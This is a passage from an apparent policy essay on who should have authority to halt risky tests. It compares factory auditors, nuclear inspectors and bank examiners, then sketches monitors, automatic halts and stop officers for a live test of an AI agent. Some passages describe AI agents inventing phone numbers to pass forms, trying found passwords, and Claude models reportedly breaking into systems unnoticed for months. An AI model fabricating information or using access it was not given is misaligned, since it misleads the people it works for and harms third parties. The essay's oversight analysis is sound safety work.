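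Transluce comes closest to combining independent judgement with some influence over the outcome. It accepts no payment, and it can take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. The committee can delay a release, but Transluce can't require it to. If Transluce finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it can tell the company and the committee, but its agreement prevents it from publishing the result.

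## Does independent oversight work better, and what does it cost?

No one knows yet whether outside evaluators make AI tests safer, because AI companies only recently began giving them access. In other industries, governments have relied on outside auditors and inspectors for decades. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned some factories to a more independent auditing system and left the rest under the old one.

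### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative to this arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

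The old system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around two large cities. The researchers changed the audit system for 233 of them, chosen at random. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least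 accurate quarter received 35,000. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

The researchers also rechecked some of those 240 plants and found that auditors under the old system often reported false readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the rechecks put the figure at 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the readings from the rechecks. Auditors who invent readings have good reason to choose ones just below the limit, which are legal but not suspiciously low.

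Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of rechecks.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at the plants that had hired them, so the result isn't explained by more honest auditors being keener to join the new system. Choosing auditors of better character would not have solved the problem, because the same firm could be fairly honest at one factory and dishonest at another in the same season.

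About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system, a difference that a later summary by Duflo and colleagues describes as a 28% reduction. This estimate is less certain than the one for honesty because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

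The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator mostly cut off electricity or water for extreme pollution and seldom did so to plants slightly over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had imposed such penalties on about 10% of the plants. The auditors could not halt anything themselves, but their reports changed what factories did because the regulator could close a factory and was known to do so.

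### Which part of the reform worked?

The trial can't show which parts of the new system mattered, because every plant in it got random assignment, pooled pay and rechecks together, with bonuses added for all of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even if somebody rechecked the readings. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which is some evidence that they had an effect, but something else could have changed at the same time.

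An organisation that copies only the common pool, or only the random assignment, therefore has no basis for expecting an 80% improvement. The rechecks may even have produced most of the improvement, in which case an auditor the plant chose might be almost as honest if somebody rechecked her work often enough. That would be bad news for people who oversee risky tests, because rechecking is the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure soot again ten days later, but if an overseer stops a test, nobody can find out whether it would have ended badly.

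An overseer who can halt a test faces more pressure than an auditor who reports a high reading, because a halt costs the sponsor money at once, while the auditor's report costs the plant money only if the regulator acts on it. The experiment can't show whether a fixed fee and random assignment would be enough to protect the overseer from that pressure.

The new system nearly doubled the auditors' fees. The researchers estimate that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits, mainly from cleaner air and water. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they counted only some of what plants spent on reducing pollution. The trial also lasted only two years, and the people doing the rechecks might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's government thought the results good enough to adopt the reforms officially in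 January 2015.

### Inspectors who work inside the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations its own employees, called *resident inspectors*, at every operating nuclear power plant. The practice began in 1978, and each plant now has two. They take no money from the plant and report to an agency that can order the plant to shut down. But they spend years among its staff, and Congress worried early on that they would lose their objectivity.

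The NRC's main answer was to limit how long an inspector could stay at one plant. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, describes repeated changes to the limit. It was three years in 1980 and five in 1981. In 1983 Congress's auditors advised against any fixed limit, because inspectors took one to two years to get to know a plant. The NRC dropped the limit in 1984, restored the five-year limit in 1988 and began moving to seven years in the late 1990s. In September 2025 it approved a ten-year limit.

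Suppose an inspector needs two years to learn a plant. On a three-year tour, she knows it well for only a third of her time there. That share rises to 60% on a five-year tour, 71% on a seven-year tour and 80% on a ten-year tour. The early extensions therefore added much more expertise than the latest one. If familiarity erodes objectivity, it presumably keeps eroding it in years eight, nine and ten.

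*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records that the NRC approved the latest extension because it still had difficulty filling inspector posts. Inspectors live near their plants, so a limit on their time at one plant forces them to move house. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) names these moves as an obstacle to recruiting and keeping inspectors. Moving them is also expensive. In 1997 the NRC expected to save $1.75 million by suspending its five-year limit for two years.

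High turnover can defeat the purpose of having someone on site. In the 1997 financial year, 39 inspectors left the resident programme, about 22% of the total and twice the rate of three years earlier. That November, the junior residents had been at their current plants for an average of 1.36 years, so many were still learning how the plant worked. The relocation rule may not have caused most of those departures. But if a limit meant to stop inspectors from becoming too friendly makes the job less attractive, plants could end up with inspectors who know too little to object.

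There is little evidence that the limits protected objectivity. Callan thought the five-year rule appeared to have helped, but offered no measurements. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), NRC staff concluded that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity on longer tours. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* describes some of these safeguards. Inspectors must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and a manager should watch each of them at work at least once a year.

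The same manual defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards the plant, so a needlessly harsh inspector is not objective either. Senior managers ask plants how the NRC is doing its job. This is a sensible way to discover hostile inspectors, but it also gives inspectors who know about it a small reason to be agreeable.

In 2025 the NRC missed its target for inspectors' experience at other sites. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, blames a government shutdown and expects the shortfall to be temporary. Longer-lasting reforms, which the NRC adopted in March 2026, should cut the hours spent on routine direct inspections by 38%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC is keeping both residents at each plant but sending smaller regional teams less often. These teams are best placed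 to notice when a resident has become too close to the plant.

By 2028, plant operators will lead the mock attacks that test their own security while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Similarly, the guard contractor at Y-12 helped plan the tests of its own guards. One NRC employee told the news outlet KQ2 that the cuts in inspections probably wouldn't lead to another major accident, given the industry's strong focus on safety, but that inspectors could miss things.

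### Bank examiners and deference

Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks is less encouraging than it sounds. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks and had teams of examiners working inside them before the 2008 financial crisis. David Beim (2014), a finance professor at Columbia University, later told the Senate that the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, had asked him in 2009 to review its work on risks to the financial system.

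Beim's report, initially confidential but later made public, found that the examiners depended on staying on friendly terms with the banks' staff and often thought avoiding confrontation made their work easier. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* quotes the report's description of "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press them to change.

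The banks didn't employ these examiners and couldn't dismiss them. But the examiners needed bankers to explain complicated businesses, and people explain more to someone they like. One employee told Beim that examiners' loyalties began to shift within three weeks on the job. If that is even roughly right, a limit of seven or ten years would be far too long to prevent the shift.

Some deference might be justified if it gets an examiner more information, since a bank may tell a hostile examiner as little as the law allows. But the information is of little use if the examiner then hesitates to ask for changes, as Beim found examiners did. An overseer can lose her independence because she needs cooperation as well as because of money. The remedy for needing cooperation is a right to see the records without it.

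Beim's evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. He relied on interviews after a disaster, when everyone was looking for an explanation, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked outside the banks. But complaints continued after his review, and in 2014 a U.S. Senate subcommittee discussed former employees' reports about the teams at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. One of those employees, Carmen Segarra, had secretly recorded meetings while examining Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed fired her in 2012 and denied that her findings were the reason, and a court later dismissed her lawsuit.

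Moving examiners out of the banks would reduce this closeness, but the examiners would also see less. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) calls on-site inspection the most effective method. This is compatible with Beim's finding, because an on-site inspector may notice more problems and still be less willing to object to them.

### The case for the interested insider

The usual argument for using an outsider is that she has no reason to care whether the test succeeds, but this is also the best argument against using one. In the earlier model of stopping thresholds, an outsider who would be blamed for an accident but loses nothing from a delay has a threshold of zero. Every test carries some risk, so she would stop all of them if she followed her incentives.

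It would also be hard to tell when she had stopped a test unnecessarily. If she lets a dangerous test continue, there may be an accident and an investigation, but if she stops a safe one, nothing happens to show that she was wrong. Her caution can also create danger. Tests reveal faults, and a fault that a company doesn't find on a test track because she stopped the test may turn up later on a public road.

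Insiders also know more and can act sooner. The engineer who built a machine may recognise a bad noise that means nothing to a visitor, and even a full-time inspector may need two years to learn what the engineer knows at the outset. This is one reason American aviation regulators let manufacturers' employees check aircraft designs. When a test goes wrong in seconds, the person at the controls is the only overseer who can act in time.

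Insiders' knowledge and speed are good reasons to let them stop a test, but much weaker reasons to let only them stop it, because expertise is no protection when the expert would rather continue. Sharing the danger doesn't always make an insider careful enough either. Stockton Rush knew his submersible better than almost anyone and died in it.

Excessive caution is a more serious problem, and independence alone doesn't solve it. The Gujarat trial suggests a partial answer, because its bonuses rewarded auditors for matching the rechecks rather than for reporting high pollution. An employer could judge an outside overseer on needless stops as well as missed dangers, but only where someone can later establish whether the test was dangerous.

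### What does a second reviewer add?

An organisation can let either an insider or an outsider halt a test alone. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of dangerous tests and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, both will miss 9% of dangerous tests (0.3 × 0.3). But a safe test goes ahead only if both reviewers allow it, which happens 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so together they wrongly stop 19% of safe tests.

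| Arrangement | Dangerous tests missed | Safe tests wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Two with independent errors, either may halt | 9% | 19% |
| Two with independent errors, both must agree to halt | 51% | 1% |
| Two who miss the same dangers, either may halt | 30% | 10% to 19% |

In the last row, two reviewers share a stake. If both want the test to finish for the same reason, they may overlook the same warnings, and together they still miss 30%. Their false alarms may be unrelated to that stake, and so may not coincide. In the worst case, the organisation has nearly twice as many needless stops and no extra safety.

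Real pairs of reviewers will usually fall in between. If each misses a share *m* of dangers and the correlation between their misses is *r*, together they miss *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). With *m* at 30% and *r* at 0.5, they miss 19.5% of dangers.

Two insiders may share blind spots, which is a reason to pair an insider with an outsider even if the outsider is less capable. The insider may miss a danger because she wants the test to work, and the outsider because he doesn't understand the machine, and there is no obvious reason for those errors to coincide. Suppose the insider misses 30% of dangers and wrongly stops 10% of safe tests, while the outsider misses 40% and wrongly stops 15%. If either can stop a test and their errors are independent, together they miss 12% of dangers and wrongly stop 23.5% of safe tests. Adding a second insider with the same blind spots as the first would leave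 the misses at 30%.

Whether the extra stops are worth it depends on how many tests are dangerous. In the earlier example, an accident did 1,000 units of harm and stopping a test did 10. With those figures, the second independent reviewer in the table is worth having if more than about one test in 230 would end in an accident. If 50 tests in 1,000 would, that reviewer prevents ten or eleven accidents and adds about 85 needless stops, so the benefit far outweighs the harm. If only one in 1,000 would, the needless stops do about four times as much harm as the reviewer prevents. These figures leave out the reviewer's salary. A second reviewer therefore makes sense for a risky test but would be wasteful for most routine ones.

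### What evidence would settle the balance?

The percentages in the table are invented, because nobody has measured how often interested and independent overseers miss the dangers of real tests, or how often they stop safe ones. An experiment could measure both by hiding known faults in some simulated tests and leaving others sound, then asking insiders and outsiders separately whether to stop each one. With 100 planted faults, two reviewers who each missed 30% would both miss about nine of the same faults if their errors were independent, and about 30 if they had the same blind spots, a difference so large that chance is very unlikely to hide it.

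In an experiment on oversight, insiders would have to lose something real by stopping the work, such as a bonus or the chance to meet a deadline. Otherwise the experiment would remove the conflict of interest it was meant to study. Researchers could do this ethically with work that threatens nobody, such as releasing a minor piece of software, but they would then have to guess how far the results applied to a reactor, where the overseer has more to fear.

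A larger version of the Gujarat trial could show which parts of the reform matter. The reform's four parts can be combined in 16 ways, so dividing 473 plants among them would leave only about 30 for each combination. Testing only the most plausible combinations, such as rechecks with and without random assignment, would take fewer plants and be more useful.

The NRC is already moving its resident inspectors to ten-year tours. If it chose at random which plants switched first, visiting teams could compare their findings with the resident inspectors' reports and see whether the longer-serving residents missed more. The commission ordered its staff to assess the effects of the longer tours, but the order mentions only recruitment and retention.

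## What arrangement would a risky AI test need?

Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its unreleased agent can handle long errands on the live internet, such as finding a supplier, comparing quotes and booking a delivery. The company plans to run 100 copies for ten days, completing about 2,000 errands a day. A simulated web wouldn't show how the agent copes with real websites, so the test has a legitimate purpose. But the agent might submit false information or break into somebody's system, as Claude models did in 2026.

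The research lead who proposes the test wants the results before a launch review at the end of the month. She may be honest and competent, but she has a stake in finishing, so other people need to decide when the test stops.

### Before the test

The proposer writes down what the test should reveal, what could go wrong and what results she expects. A surprisingly clean result would then prompt an investigation, as the computer's prediction did at Y-12. She also has the burden of proving that the monitoring works, and the test doesn't start unless she does.

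To check the monitoring, people outside her team plant harmless actions that look like violations, without telling the engineers who built the alarms what to expect. If the alarms catch all 60 planted actions, the company can be about 95% confident that the alarms miss fewer than one in twenty actions of that kind. Real violations may be subtler than planted ones, so the alarms could miss a larger share of them.

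The company also fixes its stopping rules before the first run. For example, a program might halt all 100 copies if any of them tries a password it wasn't given or sends a form to an emergency service. It would also halt them if the logs stopped arriving for ten seconds, much as a range safety officer ends a flight after losing track of the rocket.

These halts have to be automatic because the agent works faster than a person can respond. If each copy acts every five seconds, the 100 copies take 20 actions a second. A person who needs 30 seconds to read an alert and press a button lets through about 600 more actions, while a program that reacts within a second lets through about 20.

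Automatic halts also have to be narrow. If a checker wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions, as Claude Code's did, and each error halted the whole test, the test would halt about every 12 seconds. A broad checker should therefore block only the doubtful action, and only a few unmistakable events should halt the whole test. A person also reads 200 randomly chosen transcripts a day to look for problems that nobody thought to write a rule about.

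### Who does what?

The table assigns the five roles. The "stop officer" is the person who holds stop authority.

| Role | Who appoints and pays | What they see | What they may do alone | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Research department | The plan, and results after the monitor has checked them | Withdraw the test | Head of research |
| Operator | Research department, with full pay for abandoned runs | The agent's actions as they happen | Pause the test | Head of research, and the stop officer on safety |
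| Monitor | Security department, from a budget that research doesn't control | All logs, alarms and staff messages about the test | Pause the test and recommend a halt | Stop officer |
| Stop officer | A committee of the board, for one fixed term | Everything the monitor sees | Halt the test, or lift a brief pause if no stopping rule has been met | The board committee |
| Restart approver | A pool funded by several AI companies, which assigns an outside adviser at random for a flat fee | The incident report and the evidence behind it | Refuse a restart | The board committee and the pool's managers |

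Only one person would have the authority to stop the test, because two people with the same duty may each leave it to the other. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight in four fields, and in the hiring case it exposed this risk between two official overseers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, the people who oversaw an AI grading system also asked for clearly defined roles and tasks, though the study had only four groups of three people.

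The stop officer is still on the company's payroll, and the board that appoints her wants the company to succeed. Separating her from the research department frees her from the pressure of its deadline, but the company still has a stake in the test, so an outsider has to approve a restart.

### A refusal, a halt and a restart

On the third day, the monitor finds that the agent invented a phone number in 3 of the 200 transcripts to get past forms that required one. That suggests about 30 cases among the day's 2,000 errands. No stopping rule covers this, but he recommends a halt.

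The stop officer refuses to halt the test because the forms only requested price lists and the operator can tell the agent to skip any form that asks for a phone number. Within an hour she writes down this reason and adds that she will halt the test if the agent invents anything else. Unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch, who received no such notice, the board committee and the outside adviser receive copies.

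She has to write a reason only when she refuses to stop, so paperwork never discourages a halt.

On the fifth day, one copy finds a password on a web page and tries it on a county's records site. The program halts all 100 copies. The operator thinks the password was a public demonstration login, and the proposer points out that half her data is missing. They may both be right, but neither can restart the test. The company tells the county the same day, without waiting to find out whether the agent did any damage.

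Before a restart, the monitor searches the earlier logs for similar attempts. The engineers stop the agent from using passwords it finds, and people outside their team test the change with new planted cases. The stop officer then gives her opinion, and the adviser decides whether to restart.

The county replies that it publishes the password for visitors, so the halt was a false alarm. The adviser approves the restart on the seventh day. The launch review moves back by two days and a central budget pays for the delay, so the research team has less reason to resent the halt. Nobody counts the false alarm against the stop officer or the engineer who wrote the rule. Later reviewers consider only whether the two acted reasonably on what they knew at the time.

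### The evidence for each feature

| Feature | Failure it answers | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the sponsor assigns and pays the reviewer | Gujarat's auditors reported false readings for the factories that hired them | Experimental for auditors, as part of a larger reform; only argued for people who stop tests |
| Stopping rules fixed in advance | Early results made clofibrate look as if it saved lives | Mathematical, with long use in clinical trials; only argued for AI |
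| The proposer must show that the test is safe enough | Thiokol's engineers had to prove a launch unsafe | Cases |
| Automatic halt | Nobody noticed Claude's break-ins for months | Cases, mainly from rocket launches |
| One named stop officer | Two overseers may each leave a problem to the other | Argued |
| Written reason for refusing to stop | Senior launch officials never heard the engineers' objection | Cases |
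| Outside approval of a restart | Thiokol's managers reversed their own decision | Cases |
| Protection for whoever stops a safe test | Tesla's supervisors objected when drivers took over early | Cases for the failure; only argued for the remedy |

The cases cited in support of some features mostly show that the failure happens, not that the feature would have prevented it. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, and its parts could work against each other. For example, if every halt led to a two-day review, an operator with a small doubt might not mention it. The stop officer can therefore lift a brief pause herself, and the adviser becomes involved only after a full halt.

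### Matching the arrangement to the stakes

This would be far too much for most tests. If the agent were using copies of websites on a sealed network, another team in the company could have the authority to stop the test, as long as that team didn't share the research team's deadline. A test on the live internet is serious enough to need the outside adviser.

An outside body should have the legal power to halt the most dangerous tests, such as one that might let an agent copy itself onto computers the company doesn't control. An adviser isn't enough for these tests, because the company could ignore the adviser or end the contract, and the people at risk might live anywhere and have no say. One possible dividing line is Illinois law's definition of a *catastrophic risk* as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

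Scaling review to the severity of each test saves much work. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests a year, of which 900 are minor and need two hours of review each, 95 are serious and need 40 hours each, and five are grave and need 400 hours each. The reviews would take 7,600 hours in total, which is the work of four to five full-time reviewers. Giving every test 400 hours would take about 235 reviewers.

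The proposer has a reason to call her test minor, or to split a serious test into several small ones, so another team should be able to raise a test's category but not lower it. The outside adviser could also recheck a random sample of the tests classed as minor, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

### Secrecy, speed and the stop officer's own interests

A company that fears leaks has a good reason to limit what an outside adviser publishes, but a weaker reason to limit what the adviser sees. The adviser mainly needs to know what the agent did and what the company changed, though sometimes the agent's training matters too, for instance if it practised on similar tests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* offers a model for these cases. It gives auditors access to unredacted documents, but lets the company make them read the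 documents on its premises and restrict note-taking.

The review before the test also takes time. A company could review its riskiest tests during a waiting period like the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for new frontier models. But a rival that skipped the review would gain two weeks, and only a rule that applied to both companies would remove that advantage.

Expertise may be harder to find, because most people who understand these agents work for AI companies or hope to. The adviser needs to know enough to recognise a poor explanation, but doesn't have to find the fault alone, because insiders are watching too. A shared pool would also let several companies use the same few experts.

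The stop officer has interests of her own. Under the protections described above, she loses nothing by halting a test needlessly, so she may stop too many. The company could give her regular drills that include both safe and dangerous tests, and judge her on needless halts as well as missed dangers. She may also want a better job at the company or at a competitor, so her contract should bar her from taking either for a year or two after her term.

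Officials at an outside body would have interests too. They might want to look tough, or to please a government that dislikes a particular company. They should have to give written reasons for halting a test, and the company should be able to appeal while the test stays halted.

### Who outside the company could halt a test?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that require large developers to publish information about how they manage risks and to report serious incidents. None of these laws gives an outside body the job of approving or halting a test.

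California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If an incident happened on the first day of the ten-day test, the test could be over before the state heard about it.

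New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates a rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office and the attorney general share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Act doesn't let them sue (IRMI).

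New York and Illinois both require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement lists contact details and, for private companies, owners. A company could file a complete statement and then run a very dangerous test.

Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers from 2028 to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's safety requirements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California and New York don't require this. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. A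 yearly audit would also come too late to stop a ten-day test.

Illinois developers must also send a state agency a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. It generally requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, except in certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. The password attempt in the example and the false police tip probably wouldn't count.

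The enacted version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law applies these duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which take in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

A developer can also face these penalties for breaking its own published safety framework. If the company in the example wrote its stopping rules into that framework, the state could fine it for ignoring them. This would give the stop officer some legal support, though the state still couldn't halt the test. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to publish vague rules. A company can revise its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

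Illinois protects employees responsible for safety if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reporting, but not halting a test. An employee who stopped a safe test and reported nothing would need her contract or another law to protect her. The protection wouldn't cover the outside adviser, who wouldn't be an employee.

### The November 2026 proposals

Of the measures discussed here, only Dario Amodei's proposals would expressly let someone outside the company halt a test. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined five principles for legislation in the essay that announced the company's training delay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes them in detail. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies,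 or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Laws would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development and how quickly the whole industry advanced.

The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants officials to follow a defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That seems wise, but a process with notices and hearings could take longer than the test. A law meant to stop a test in progress would need to let officials halt it first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. It would also have to make clear that "internal use" includes an experiment like the one in the example.

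Amodei argues that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one careless company could endanger the public. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Anthropic would judge that for itself, without a condition fixed in advance. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a stopping rule. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, they called for shared limits on AI's abilities and for companies to prove their safeguards before passing the next limit.

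The people making these proposals have a stake in them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may benefit from rules that slow everyone equally. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

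David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs but the plan wouldn't work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. If compliance cost $2 million a year, for instance, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 40% for one with $5 million.

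Exempting small companies, as the Illinois law does for its most demanding duties, answers much of this complaint, but a small company could still run a dangerous test. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially those that users can download and alter. Rules based on the danger of the test would fit the evidence better than rules based on revenue, but officials could check revenue much more easily.

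According to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks prefers product liability to official approval. Making a company pay for the harm it causes would give it a reason to stop sooner, without requiring a regulator to understand every test. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Product liability also fits an unreleased agent poorly, because the company hasn't supplied it to anyone. A lawsuit after an accident can't halt the test that caused it, although the threat of a lawsuit might lead the company to halt the test voluntarily.

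No new federal law had followed by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Without a new law, the stop officer in the example would have only the authority the company's board chose to give her.
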